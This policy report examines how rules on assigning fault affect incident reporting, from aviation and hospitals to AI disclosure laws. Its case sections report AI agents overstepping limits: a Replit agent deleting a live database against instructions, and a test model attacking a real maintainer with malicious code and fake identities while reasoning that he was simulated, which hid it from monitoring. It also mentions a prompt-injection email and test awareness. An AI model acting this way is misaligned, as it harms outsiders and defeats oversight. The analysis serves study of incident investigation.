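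Pilots also receive something in return. The FAA may not use their reports to NASA as evidence against them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it will still waive the fine or suspension when the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
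- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

The FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule, so the programme limits the punishment without excusing the conduct.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 500 feet too high, but no other aircraft is nearby. A claims-based system would not record the error because nobody suffered a loss. NASA's system gives the pilot a reason to report it, especially if a controller may have noticed. This incentive also skews the data, because pilots gain most from reporting violations that someone else might discover. NASA warns that voluntary reports cannot measure how often a problem occurs.

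Airlines have a closer equivalent to the search for hard braking in a robotaxi fleet. In a voluntary FAA programme, software scans data from routine flights for events such as an unusually steep approach, whether or not anyone complained. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the data to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Protection in private lawsuits is less certain. In 1997, a federal court in Florida recognised a limited privilege for safety reports that airline employees had filed under another programme, but a federal court in Kentucky declined to do so in 2008.

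Commercial flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but better engines, cockpit warning systems and training also contributed, so the effect of confidential reporting is hard to isolate. There is stronger evidence that pilots will report their own mistakes in large numbers when they trust the recipient and have something to gain.

NASA's bargain depends on a regulator agreeing not to suspend a person's licence, and engineers at AI companies have no such licence. The companies mainly fear lawsuits, lost customers and rivals, and the bargain would not protect them from any of these. It could work better for safety drivers and the remote staff who assist robotaxis, since they may worry about being blamed for a mistake. The Sandhaus interviews suggest that AI developers also treat knowledge of failures as a competitive advantage, so they might resist a system that passed one company's warning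 to the others.

### Accident reports that juries cannot see

The United States also protects the analysis of transport accidents. Under a federal statute, nobody may use any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. Courts can admit the factual reports by the board's investigators, which the board treats separately. The relatives of the drivers killed in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash could therefore use the car's recorded speed, but could not show a jury the board's conclusion about how Ford had integrated its speed control.

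Manufacturers and airlines can join an NTSB investigation and supply technical experts, but they cannot send lawyers or insurers' representatives. Ford's engineers helped to decrypt the cars' data under this arrangement. The company had less reason to fear the report in court, though claimants could still have their own experts analyse the same facts. Schwarcz and colleagues similarly propose releasing evidence while protecting analysis. But the board's report is public, unlike a breached company's confidential report, so other carmakers can learn from it.

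The rule protects an independent agency's work but not a developer's internal investigation. It also depends on having few enough accidents to investigate thoroughly. The NTSB took about two years to finish investigating the two Ford crashes, whereas NHTSA expects more than 9,000 crash reports and updates a year. AI developers could probably accept a similar arrangement for rare disasters, but it would do little for the collisions that insurers settle without an investigation.

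### Hospitals that admit their errors

Hospitals face a similar choice after a patient suffers an avoidable injury. Lawyers traditionally advised them to say little, since an admission could help the patient in court. From 2001, staff at the University of Michigan's hospitals instead investigated injuries and told patients what they had found. The hospitals apologised and offered compensation if care had been unreasonable. If they considered the care reasonable, they explained why and contested any lawsuit.

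The Michigan programme therefore still assigned fault, but the hospital did so early and told the patient the result. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues compared the years before and after its introduction, using 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007. They published these results in 2010:

| Measure | Before the programme | After full implementation |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 7.03 a month | 4.52 a month |
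| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 2.13 a month | 0.75 a month |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Claims fell by 36 percent, lawsuits by 65 percent and the monthly rate of total liability costs by about 59 percent. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during the later years, so it could not prove that the programme caused the improvement. But it provided good evidence that disclosure had not led to the surge in claims that some researchers had expected. Studdert and colleagues argued in 2007 that disclosure might increase claims because most patients injured by poor care never sue, and some do not know that an error occurred.

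Later programmes had mixed but mostly encouraging results. In 2018 Kachalia and colleagues reported on four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted similar programmes. Claims or legal costs improved on previous trends at some of them, and liability did not get worse at any. In 2016 Lambert, Centomani and colleagues found that a programme at the University of Illinois hospital nearly doubled incident reports and halved claims. The increase in reports matters more here than the financial savings because it suggests that staff recorded more once the hospital had committed to disclosure, although more reports do not necessarily mean fewer injuries.

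The University of Michigan had an advantage because it employed its doctors and insured itself, so the same organisation paid for errors, investigated them and could change its procedures. A robotaxi company that builds, operates and insures its own fleet is in a similar position, but when a carmaker sells Level 2 systems, its customers' insurers pay for many of the crashes.

Even a robotaxi company might save less from disclosure than Michigan did. An injured patient often suspects that something went wrong and may sue to find out what happened, so an honest explanation can prevent a lawsuit. But the driver who hit the taxi from behind probably assumes the accident was their own fault. Telling that driver that the taxi braked for steam invites a claim they would not otherwise have made.

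### What hospitals learn from being sued

These programmes all protect people from some consequence of reporting, on the theory that fear of blame makes people withhold information. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, found evidence that lawsuits can also reveal information. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), she surveyed hundreds of people who manage risk and patient safety in American hospitals and interviewed 35.

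Many told her that their hospitals used lawsuits to find weaknesses. A claim could alert them to an injury that no employee had reported. Lawyers then gathered records, questioned witnesses under oath and hired medical experts, often producing a more detailed account than the hospital's own review. Staff could also compare closed cases to look for recurring problems in a department or procedure.

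Anaesthetists used the last of these methods on a national scale. In the 1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began collecting insurers' files on closed malpractice claims. Reviewers found many deaths and brain injuries caused by a lack of oxygen, and judged that better monitoring could have prevented many of them. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to reduce deaths sharply. Equipment and training also improved in other ways during the same period, so the project does not account for the whole reduction.

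Schwartz's evidence comes largely from people whose job is to learn from errors, and they may overestimate how well their hospitals do so. It also does not measure whether patients became safer. Most injured patients never sue, and a lawsuit can take years to produce useful information. An organisation also has to want to learn from lawsuits. In an earlier study of American police forces (2010), Schwartz found that many did not systematically gather information from lawsuits against their officers.

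Her findings are still evidence that less liability does not always produce better safety data. In the Florida case against Tesla, lawyers recovered data that the company said it did not have, and they might never have looked if the law had prevented the victims from suing. For AI developers, protected reporting and lawsuits would probably reveal different incidents, with lawsuits contributing most when a serious injury leads someone to suspect the AI system.

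Reports can be protected without abolishing lawsuits. In 2005, Congress created a federal privilege for certain analyses that healthcare providers prepare for patient safety organisations. The privilege does not cover the original medical records, so an injured patient can still obtain the evidence needed for a claim. The equivalent rule for an AI system would protect the engineers' analysis while preserving access to the logs.

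### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines several of these ideas. Based largely on recommendations from the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, it divides responsibility according to who is driving. If ministers authorise a car as self-driving, its human user will generally be immune from prosecution for how it drives while the system is in control. For instance, the user could not be convicted if the car ran a red light, but would remain responsible for matters such as insurance.

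Some cars will be able to ask the user to take over. When one does, the immunity continues for a set transition period and then ends, whether or not the user has responded. This is similar to Koopman and Widen's proposed ten-second rule, except that the length of the period can depend on the system. It has the same weakness, which is that a user may need longer than the period allows.

The company behind the system is responsible for how it drives, and regulators will be able to fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. The company commits an offence if it gives regulators false or misleading safety information, or fails to supply safety information they require. Senior managers can also be liable. The offence is more serious if what the company concealed later leads to a death or serious injury. A company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

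The Act also provides for inspectors who will investigate incidents to reduce future risks, without establishing blame or liability. They will have legal powers to obtain evidence. Victims do not have to wait for these investigations to be compensated. Under a separate law from 2018, the insurer of an automated car pays for injuries the car causes while driving itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Unlike most individual victims, an insurer that handles many such claims has the money and expertise to pursue the data.

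This combination addresses several of the problems in the American cases. A company in Cruise's position would risk prosecution if it left out of a required report that its car had dragged a pedestrian. An inspector could examine why a taxi braked for steam even if the driver behind was plainly careless. A user with immunity might also be more willing to let investigators see a recording, which would ease the concern in the Sandhaus interviews about incriminating drivers.

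But the offence only helps if the company has the information and a rule requires the company to disclose it. It would not recover images that the taxi had already overwritten, so regulators also need to specify what companies must record and how long they must keep it. The company still faces fines and the loss of its authorisation, so it may supply what the law demands but avoid writing a candid analysis that nobody has asked for.

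The immunity also does not cover driver assistance. Someone using BlueCruise in Britain, or any other system that requires constant attention, is still the driver. The Act therefore leaves out the cars whose users are most likely to take the blame, and inspectors will focus on authorised automated vehicles.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of the system depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government said it would allow small pilots of taxi- and bus-like services from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme. In December 2025 it asked for evidence on the detailed rules and still aimed to implement the full system in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the inspectors, the user's immunity and the offences are not yet operating together, so there is no British evidence yet on whether they improve safety data.

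Some parts of this system would be easier than others to extend to other AI developers. A government could create no-blame investigators for serious AI incidents, or make it an offence to withhold safety information from them. Immunity for users would be harder to define. British officials will authorise a particular car for particular conditions, and its recorder can log when control passes to the human. But a person who edits an AI agent's plan, approves some of its actions and ignores others may never take over at a single identifiable moment.

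## How fault has been assigned in incidents with chatbots and AI agents

When a general-purpose AI model causes harm, there is usually a person or company in a position similar to a driver's. The user wrote the prompt. If the model was working as an agent, carrying out a task with tools such as a web browser or a command line, someone may have approved the harmful action. A business may have built the model into its own service, or an outside tester may have chosen the conditions in which it misbehaved.

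Blaming one of these people can be fair, since an agent can faithfully carry out dangerous instructions from a trusted user, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out. But a person who has approved dozens of harmless commands in a morning may barely read the next one, much as the driver of a Level 2 car stops watching the road.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after a chatbot the airline had deployed on its website misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay a few hundred dollars. The tribunal did not need to know why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, and the airline offered no information about how the chatbot worked.

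### A user accused of misuse

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that he first used ChatGPT for homework. According to the complaint, ChatGPT later discussed suicide methods with him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI's monitoring system allegedly flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT allegedly mentioned suicide 1,275 times. The law firm Tyson & Mendes highlights the allegation that OpenAI had the technical ability to detect such a crisis and intervene but did not use it.

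OpenAI filed its answer in San Francisco that November, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*, and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. If anything could count as a cause, OpenAI blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted by Futurism. The company's policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, PC Gamer reports, and its terms instruct users not to rely on the output as their only source of truth. Participants in Beckers's experiment reasoned similarly when they blamed drivers for not following the car's manual.

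In product liability law, misuse is generally a weak defence if the maker could have foreseen it. A system that flags messages about suicide suggests that OpenAI expected some users to write them, so the monitoring records could undermine a misuse defence. Such records are therefore a legal risk for a developer, much like the braking log in the robotaxi example.

Both sides rely on the same conversations, which Adam's parents found on his phone. According to TechSpot, OpenAI argues that the complaint quotes them selectively. The company says the full history shows that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's reading. The counts alone prove little, because ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide may include some of the messages that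 urged him to get help.

OpenAI changed its product before a court had decided who was at fault. On the day the family sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which can alert parents if the system detects that a teenager may be in acute distress. It also began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before they answer. It made both changes about two months before it accused Adam of misuse in court.

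The sequence is evidence against the simplest worry about fault rules, that a company that blames the user will not change its product. OpenAI made changes even though the family might be able to use some of them as evidence, because California's rule against using later repairs to prove fault does not cover strict product liability. But the lawsuit and publicity probably hastened the changes. The case does not show what OpenAI would have done if the parents had never opened the phone, or had blamed only themselves.

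The court appears not to have reached a verdict by early December 2026, and similar claims have multiplied. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October 2026. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

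### An agent with access to a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had given the agent access to his project but had told it to make no further changes without his permission. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

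Some people online blamed Lemkin for trusting an agent with live data, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not. He wrote publicly that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", offered a refund and promised to find out what had happened. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, which protects later users whether or not Lemkin was careless. It also worked on a mode in which the agent could discuss a plan without changing the code.

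Most of what the public knows about the agent's conduct comes from Lemkin's screenshots of its messages. In them the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and that he could not reverse the deletion, but he later restored the data. An agent's explanation of its own mistake may be wrong, like any of its other output. To establish what happened, an investigator would need to know which commands the agent ran and what permissions it had at the time. Replit was well placed to check these because it ran the agent and hosted the database.

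Replit also had fairly little to lose by accepting fault. Lemkin had recovered his data, he had a large audience of potential customers, and a refund cost little. A less prominent user who had approved the deletion by mistake might have received a much less generous reply, or might have blamed themselves and never contacted the company.

### A test that another organisation ran

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026 it gave seven models a security challenge: to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems on 28 July, and the institute stopped all the runs within about an hour.

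Staff then reviewed all 122 runs and found that agents had taken 19 actions against real people and organisations, across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

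Anthropic could have blamed UK AISI's test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs it had misconfigured the task prompt, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour during a run. A week after the discovery, AISI acknowledged all this and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

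Yet the test conditions cannot explain everything, because Mythos 5 also went outside the task's scope in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it did so in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. This comparison is rough because the nine runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

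Anthropic's first public response focused on the testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". By October the company's emphasis had changed, and Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that it judged the model's behaviour to be severe.

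### Separating the model's part from the tester's

AISI published its own study of the model's conduct on the same day as Anthropic. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model attacked the maintainer because it sincerely mistook him for part of the exercise. During the original run, the model had described the people it targeted as "personas".

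They took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue from each version in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person.

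After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But in every run with all 16 additions, it continued the attack when it resumed the task. The researchers then added a section explicitly instructing it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs. This suggests that confusion about the test was not the whole explanation, because correcting the confusion should have stopped the attacks.

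Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the model of "motivated reasoning", meaning that its conclusions depended partly on what would let it finish the task. When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, in 90 percent of its answers it cited a file of instructions for AI coding tools in his project as a sign that he was simulated, though many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the view that he was simulated.

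They also ran 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, compared with 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. The July result is therefore unlikely to have come only from one badly designed test. However, GPT-6 Astra usually wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate is hard to interpret. The newer Claude models recognised more often that the scenarios were tests, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether Anthropic's models have improved or have become better at spotting tests.

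AISI is also changing its own procedures by introducing finer network controls, monitoring during each run, and checks that agents can solve a task by the intended route. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute has also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour. It was therefore looking for incidents that nobody had complained about.

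### Why the developer examined its model anyway

The inquiry was possible because AISI had saved the agents' actions and their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The two organisations agreed that a small number of researchers on each side could read the full transcripts and a larger group could read redacted ones. Järviniemi and colleagues consider access to the reasoning crucial to understanding the incident, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its behaviour. They could not confirm what caused the model's behaviour because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained it.

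UK AISI also treated the security of its test and the model's conduct as separate subjects, as it explains in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Because AISI had already admitted its own mistakes, Anthropic could study its model without first having to dispute who was to blame.

Incentives probably helped too. No known lawsuit followed, so Anthropic's findings carried less legal risk than OpenAI's would in the Raine case. Anthropic also had a strong engineering reason to investigate, because a tendency to ignore limits could cause trouble for any customer, not only AISI. And Anthropic could not have kept the incident secret, because a government body had already published it.

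Anthropic had an even better excuse in a related group of incidents. Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests that an outside partner had built. The test instructions told the models they had no internet access, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company still examined how the models had behaved.

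According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed only while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. METR's agreement with Anthropic also lets it question employees, who may share confidential information with it.

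A model's excuse can hide an incident even when nobody at the company believes it. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of these incidents, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A monitor that relies on an agent's own account of what it is allowed to do acts as a fault filter at the detection step, which comes first. AISI's researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model has said that the situation isn't real.

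Anthropic itself disclosed the incidents in its partner's tests. The Raine, Replit and AISI cases became public because grieving parents, a user with a following and a government institute had evidence and a reason to publish it. These cases are too few and too different to isolate the effect of a fault rule. A death, a deleted database and a failed attack would probably have produced different responses under any rule. Cases in which a user accepted the blame and reported nothing are missing, and nobody knows how many there are.

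### The records an investigator needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an inquiry into an agent requires and look for causes in the system, its surroundings and the way the agent handled the task. If a web page tricks an agent into sending private data to a stranger, for example, the page is one cause and weak filtering of the agent's inputs is another, which the developer can fix regardless of who wrote the page.

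Their list covers activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. The records are often in different hands:

| Record | What it can show | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs, including prompts, material the agent read, its reasoning and its actions | What the user asked for and what the agent did | The developer or the business that deployed the agent; the user may have the visible conversation |
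| System configuration, including standing instructions, filters and the code that connects the model to its tools | Whether the surrounding software misdirected the agent or failed to stop it | Whoever built the agent, which may not be the company that made the model |
| Model version and a log of changes | Whether an update introduced the problem, and which model to use in a reconstruction | The model's developer |
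| Tool permissions and the state of each tool | What the agent could reach and who gave it access | The user, the deploying business and the tool's provider |

AISI had the transcripts and configuration of its test, Anthropic knew how it had trained the model, and GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, had information about the fake accounts. An inquiry limited to one of them would have been incomplete. Replit had more of the relevant records, but it builds its agent on other companies' models, so those companies had some of the information about training.

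Without these records, even a well-publicised failure can remain unexplained. In 2025, security researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw. However, Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions hidden in the email for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway, two failures that would need different fixes.

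Engineers and lawyers can use the same log. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that logs can connect an agent's behaviour to specific choices by the user, which helps with attribution after an incident. A developer could therefore keep the record of a user's approval as proof that the user was responsible, but neglect the data that would explain why the agent proposed the harmful step. Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents fully.

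Rules on how long to keep logs may already preserve evidence of user fault for longer than evidence of other faults. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, but for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder on 1 March and the user notices on 5 April. Anthropic may already have deleted the log by then, unless it had detected a breach by the user.

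Keeping data longer only when a user breaks the rules helps a company deal with repeated abuse and protects everyone else's privacy, so a company may do this without trying to avoid blame. But it will preserve more evidence about misuse than about the model's mistakes. Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can also arrange for the companies to store nothing, usually because their data are sensitive. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending it when an incident needs investigation, and storing logs longer from the start when an agent does riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or using somebody's shopping accounts.

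## What frontier AI disclosure rules record and leave out

A few recent laws require the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, to report serious incidents to a government. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has one set of duties for developers of the largest models and another for AI systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment. None of these laws requires a company to state who was at fault. But each law defines how bad the harm must be, and how closely the AI must be connected to it, for an incident to be reportable. A company that thinks a person was responsible can conclude that the incident doesn't meet one of these criteria and so doesn't have to be reported.

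### State laws in America

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them, and a death or injury results.
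- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of the model causes a death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such behaviour do not count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. The property threshold is a million times the $1,000 at which a robotaxi company must report a crash to NHTSA.

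A report under SB 53 needs only the date of the incident, a plain description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it arose from the company's internal use of the model. The company does not have to explain the cause. If it discovers the cause later, it "may" amend the report but does not have to.

Members of the public can also file confidential reports through the state's online portal, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended this combination of mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

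New York's RAISE Act originally went further, covering incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" even if no such harm had occurred, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Mondaq lists a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request, as a possible qualifying event. National Law Review adds critical failures of a developer's controls and unauthorised use of a model. An agent that broke into a computer system on its own initiative might therefore have qualified as a near miss.

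The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It replaced the act's list of incidents with California's four. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the change could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. The amendment also removed most near misses, leaving a model's deception of its own developer as the only incident that requires no injury or damage.

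New York still has a shorter deadline and higher fines than California. Its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, and large developers must register with the state by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. According to Illinois Senate Democrats, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, and large developers must undergo independent audits. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that the law follows the California and New York models. She quotes Governor JB Pritzker's complaint that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation.

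Members of Congress have proposed federal rules for frontier models, but no general federal duty to report AI incidents appears to have become law by early December 2026. If one does, California and New York each have an office that may let developers comply with state law by following the federal rule, provided it is at least as strict.

### Two sets of duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build with them. Since August 2025, developers of models with "systemic risk" have had to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate. They must report "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American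 threshold.

The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. DLA Piper (2025) lists them:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough, and the property category has no fixed sum. DLA Piper notes that industry has widely criticised these terms as vague.

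The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds detail to the general duty. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. It must then provide updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The developer must describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause. Under the code, this includes the inputs that led to the harmful output, any way somebody got around the safeguards, and related patterns such as near misses.

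The second set of duties, in Article 73, applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. The EU amended the Act in July. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now take effect on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain products covered by EU safety laws follow in August 2028. Providers will therefore have little or nothing to report under Article 73 before December 2027. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu still shows the old starting date of 2 August 2026.

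Only the rules for high-risk systems require a system to record events automatically and the logs to be kept for at least six months, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the AI Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). After reporting an incident, the provider must also investigate it, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

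| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What the public can see | Records the company must keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 | No logs of incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent | An anonymised annual summary from 2028 | No logs of incidents |
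| EU, models with systemic risk | The model's developer, to the AI Office and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | No routine publication of reports | Documentation of incidents, for at least five years under the Code |
| EU, high-risk systems | The system's provider, generally to a national authority | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted infrastructure | No routine publication of reports | Automatic logs, for at least six months |

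The American laws can indirectly create a duty to keep logs. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them for not following it. A developer would therefore have to keep agents' logs for a year if its framework promised to, but could delete them after a week if the framework promised only to "maintain appropriate processes."

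### How a person's conduct can keep an incident out

The clearest fault filter in the American laws is in the definition of a catastrophic risk. A cyberattack qualifies if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That wording separates an AI system acting alone from a person using one as a tool, which is reasonable for a law about loss of control. But it excludes incidents based on what the human did, and it leaves the developer to decide how much supervision was "meaningful", such as whether clicking "approve" ninety times in a morning is enough.

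"Loss of control" raises a similar problem, because neither state's law defines it. Suppose an agent asks a hospital employee for permission to clean up a database, the employee approves, and the agent deletes medication records. A patient dies after receiving the wrong drug. The developer could sincerely argue that an agent waiting for permission was under control. Participants in the experiments on manual modes similarly blamed car owners who could have taken over but had not.

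Both states also require that the developer's activities or model would "materially contribute" to the harm. This is a test of causation, so a model can contribute materially even if a criminal was mostly to blame. The laws exclude information that anyone could have found elsewhere in a substantially similar form, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not contribute materially. Because of these exclusions, developers don't have to report every crime in which somebody used a chatbot like a search engine. Applying them requires guessing what the criminal would have done without the model.

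The phrase "directly or indirectly" in the EU AI Act makes it harder to exclude an incident on the grounds that a person made a later decision. Standard Intelligence's guide for companies gives the example of a system that gives a doctor an incorrect analysis. Under its reading, if the doctor relies on the analysis and the patient is harmed, the incident counts even though the doctor made the final decision. The guide is not an official interpretation, but its reading fits the wording of the Act.

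The difference would matter in a case like that of Adam Raine, whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide. Under SB 53, a developer could probably conclude that it had nothing to report, because its chatbot had not escaped anyone's control and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. Under the EU Code, a developer reports a death if it establishes, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model directly or indirectly led to it. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, so a company in its position might still not report. But it would have to judge whether its model may have led to the death, even indirectly, and a user's breach of its terms would not settle that.

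### Three incidents under four rules

Three invented incidents of ordinary size illustrate the practical effect of these definitions. In the first, a bookkeeper asks an AI agent to remove duplicate files, approves a long series of commands, and then approves one that deletes twelve years of accounts. Rebuilding the accounts costs $60,000.

In the second, a man falsely tells a frontier model that a logistics company has hired him to test its security. The model helps him find a weakness and write code to exploit it, and he steals customer data. The company loses $3 million.

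In the third case, an employer buys a recruitment system built on a frontier model. The system is supposed to rank applicants for a human recruiter, but the employer's staff choose the wrong setting and the system sends out rejections itself. It rejects 400 women before anyone notices that it has been scoring women lower than men with the same experience.

The table assumes that each incident happens where the rule applies and that the deadlines for the EU's largest models follow the Code.

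| Rule | The approved deletion | The deceived model | The faulty settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Nobody reports | Nobody reports | Nobody reports |
| New York, from January 2027 | Nobody reports | Nobody reports | Nobody reports |
| EU, models with systemic risk | The model's developer, but only if the loss counts as serious harm to property | The model's developer, within 5 days of learning of its model's role | The model's developer, within 15 days of learning of its model's role |
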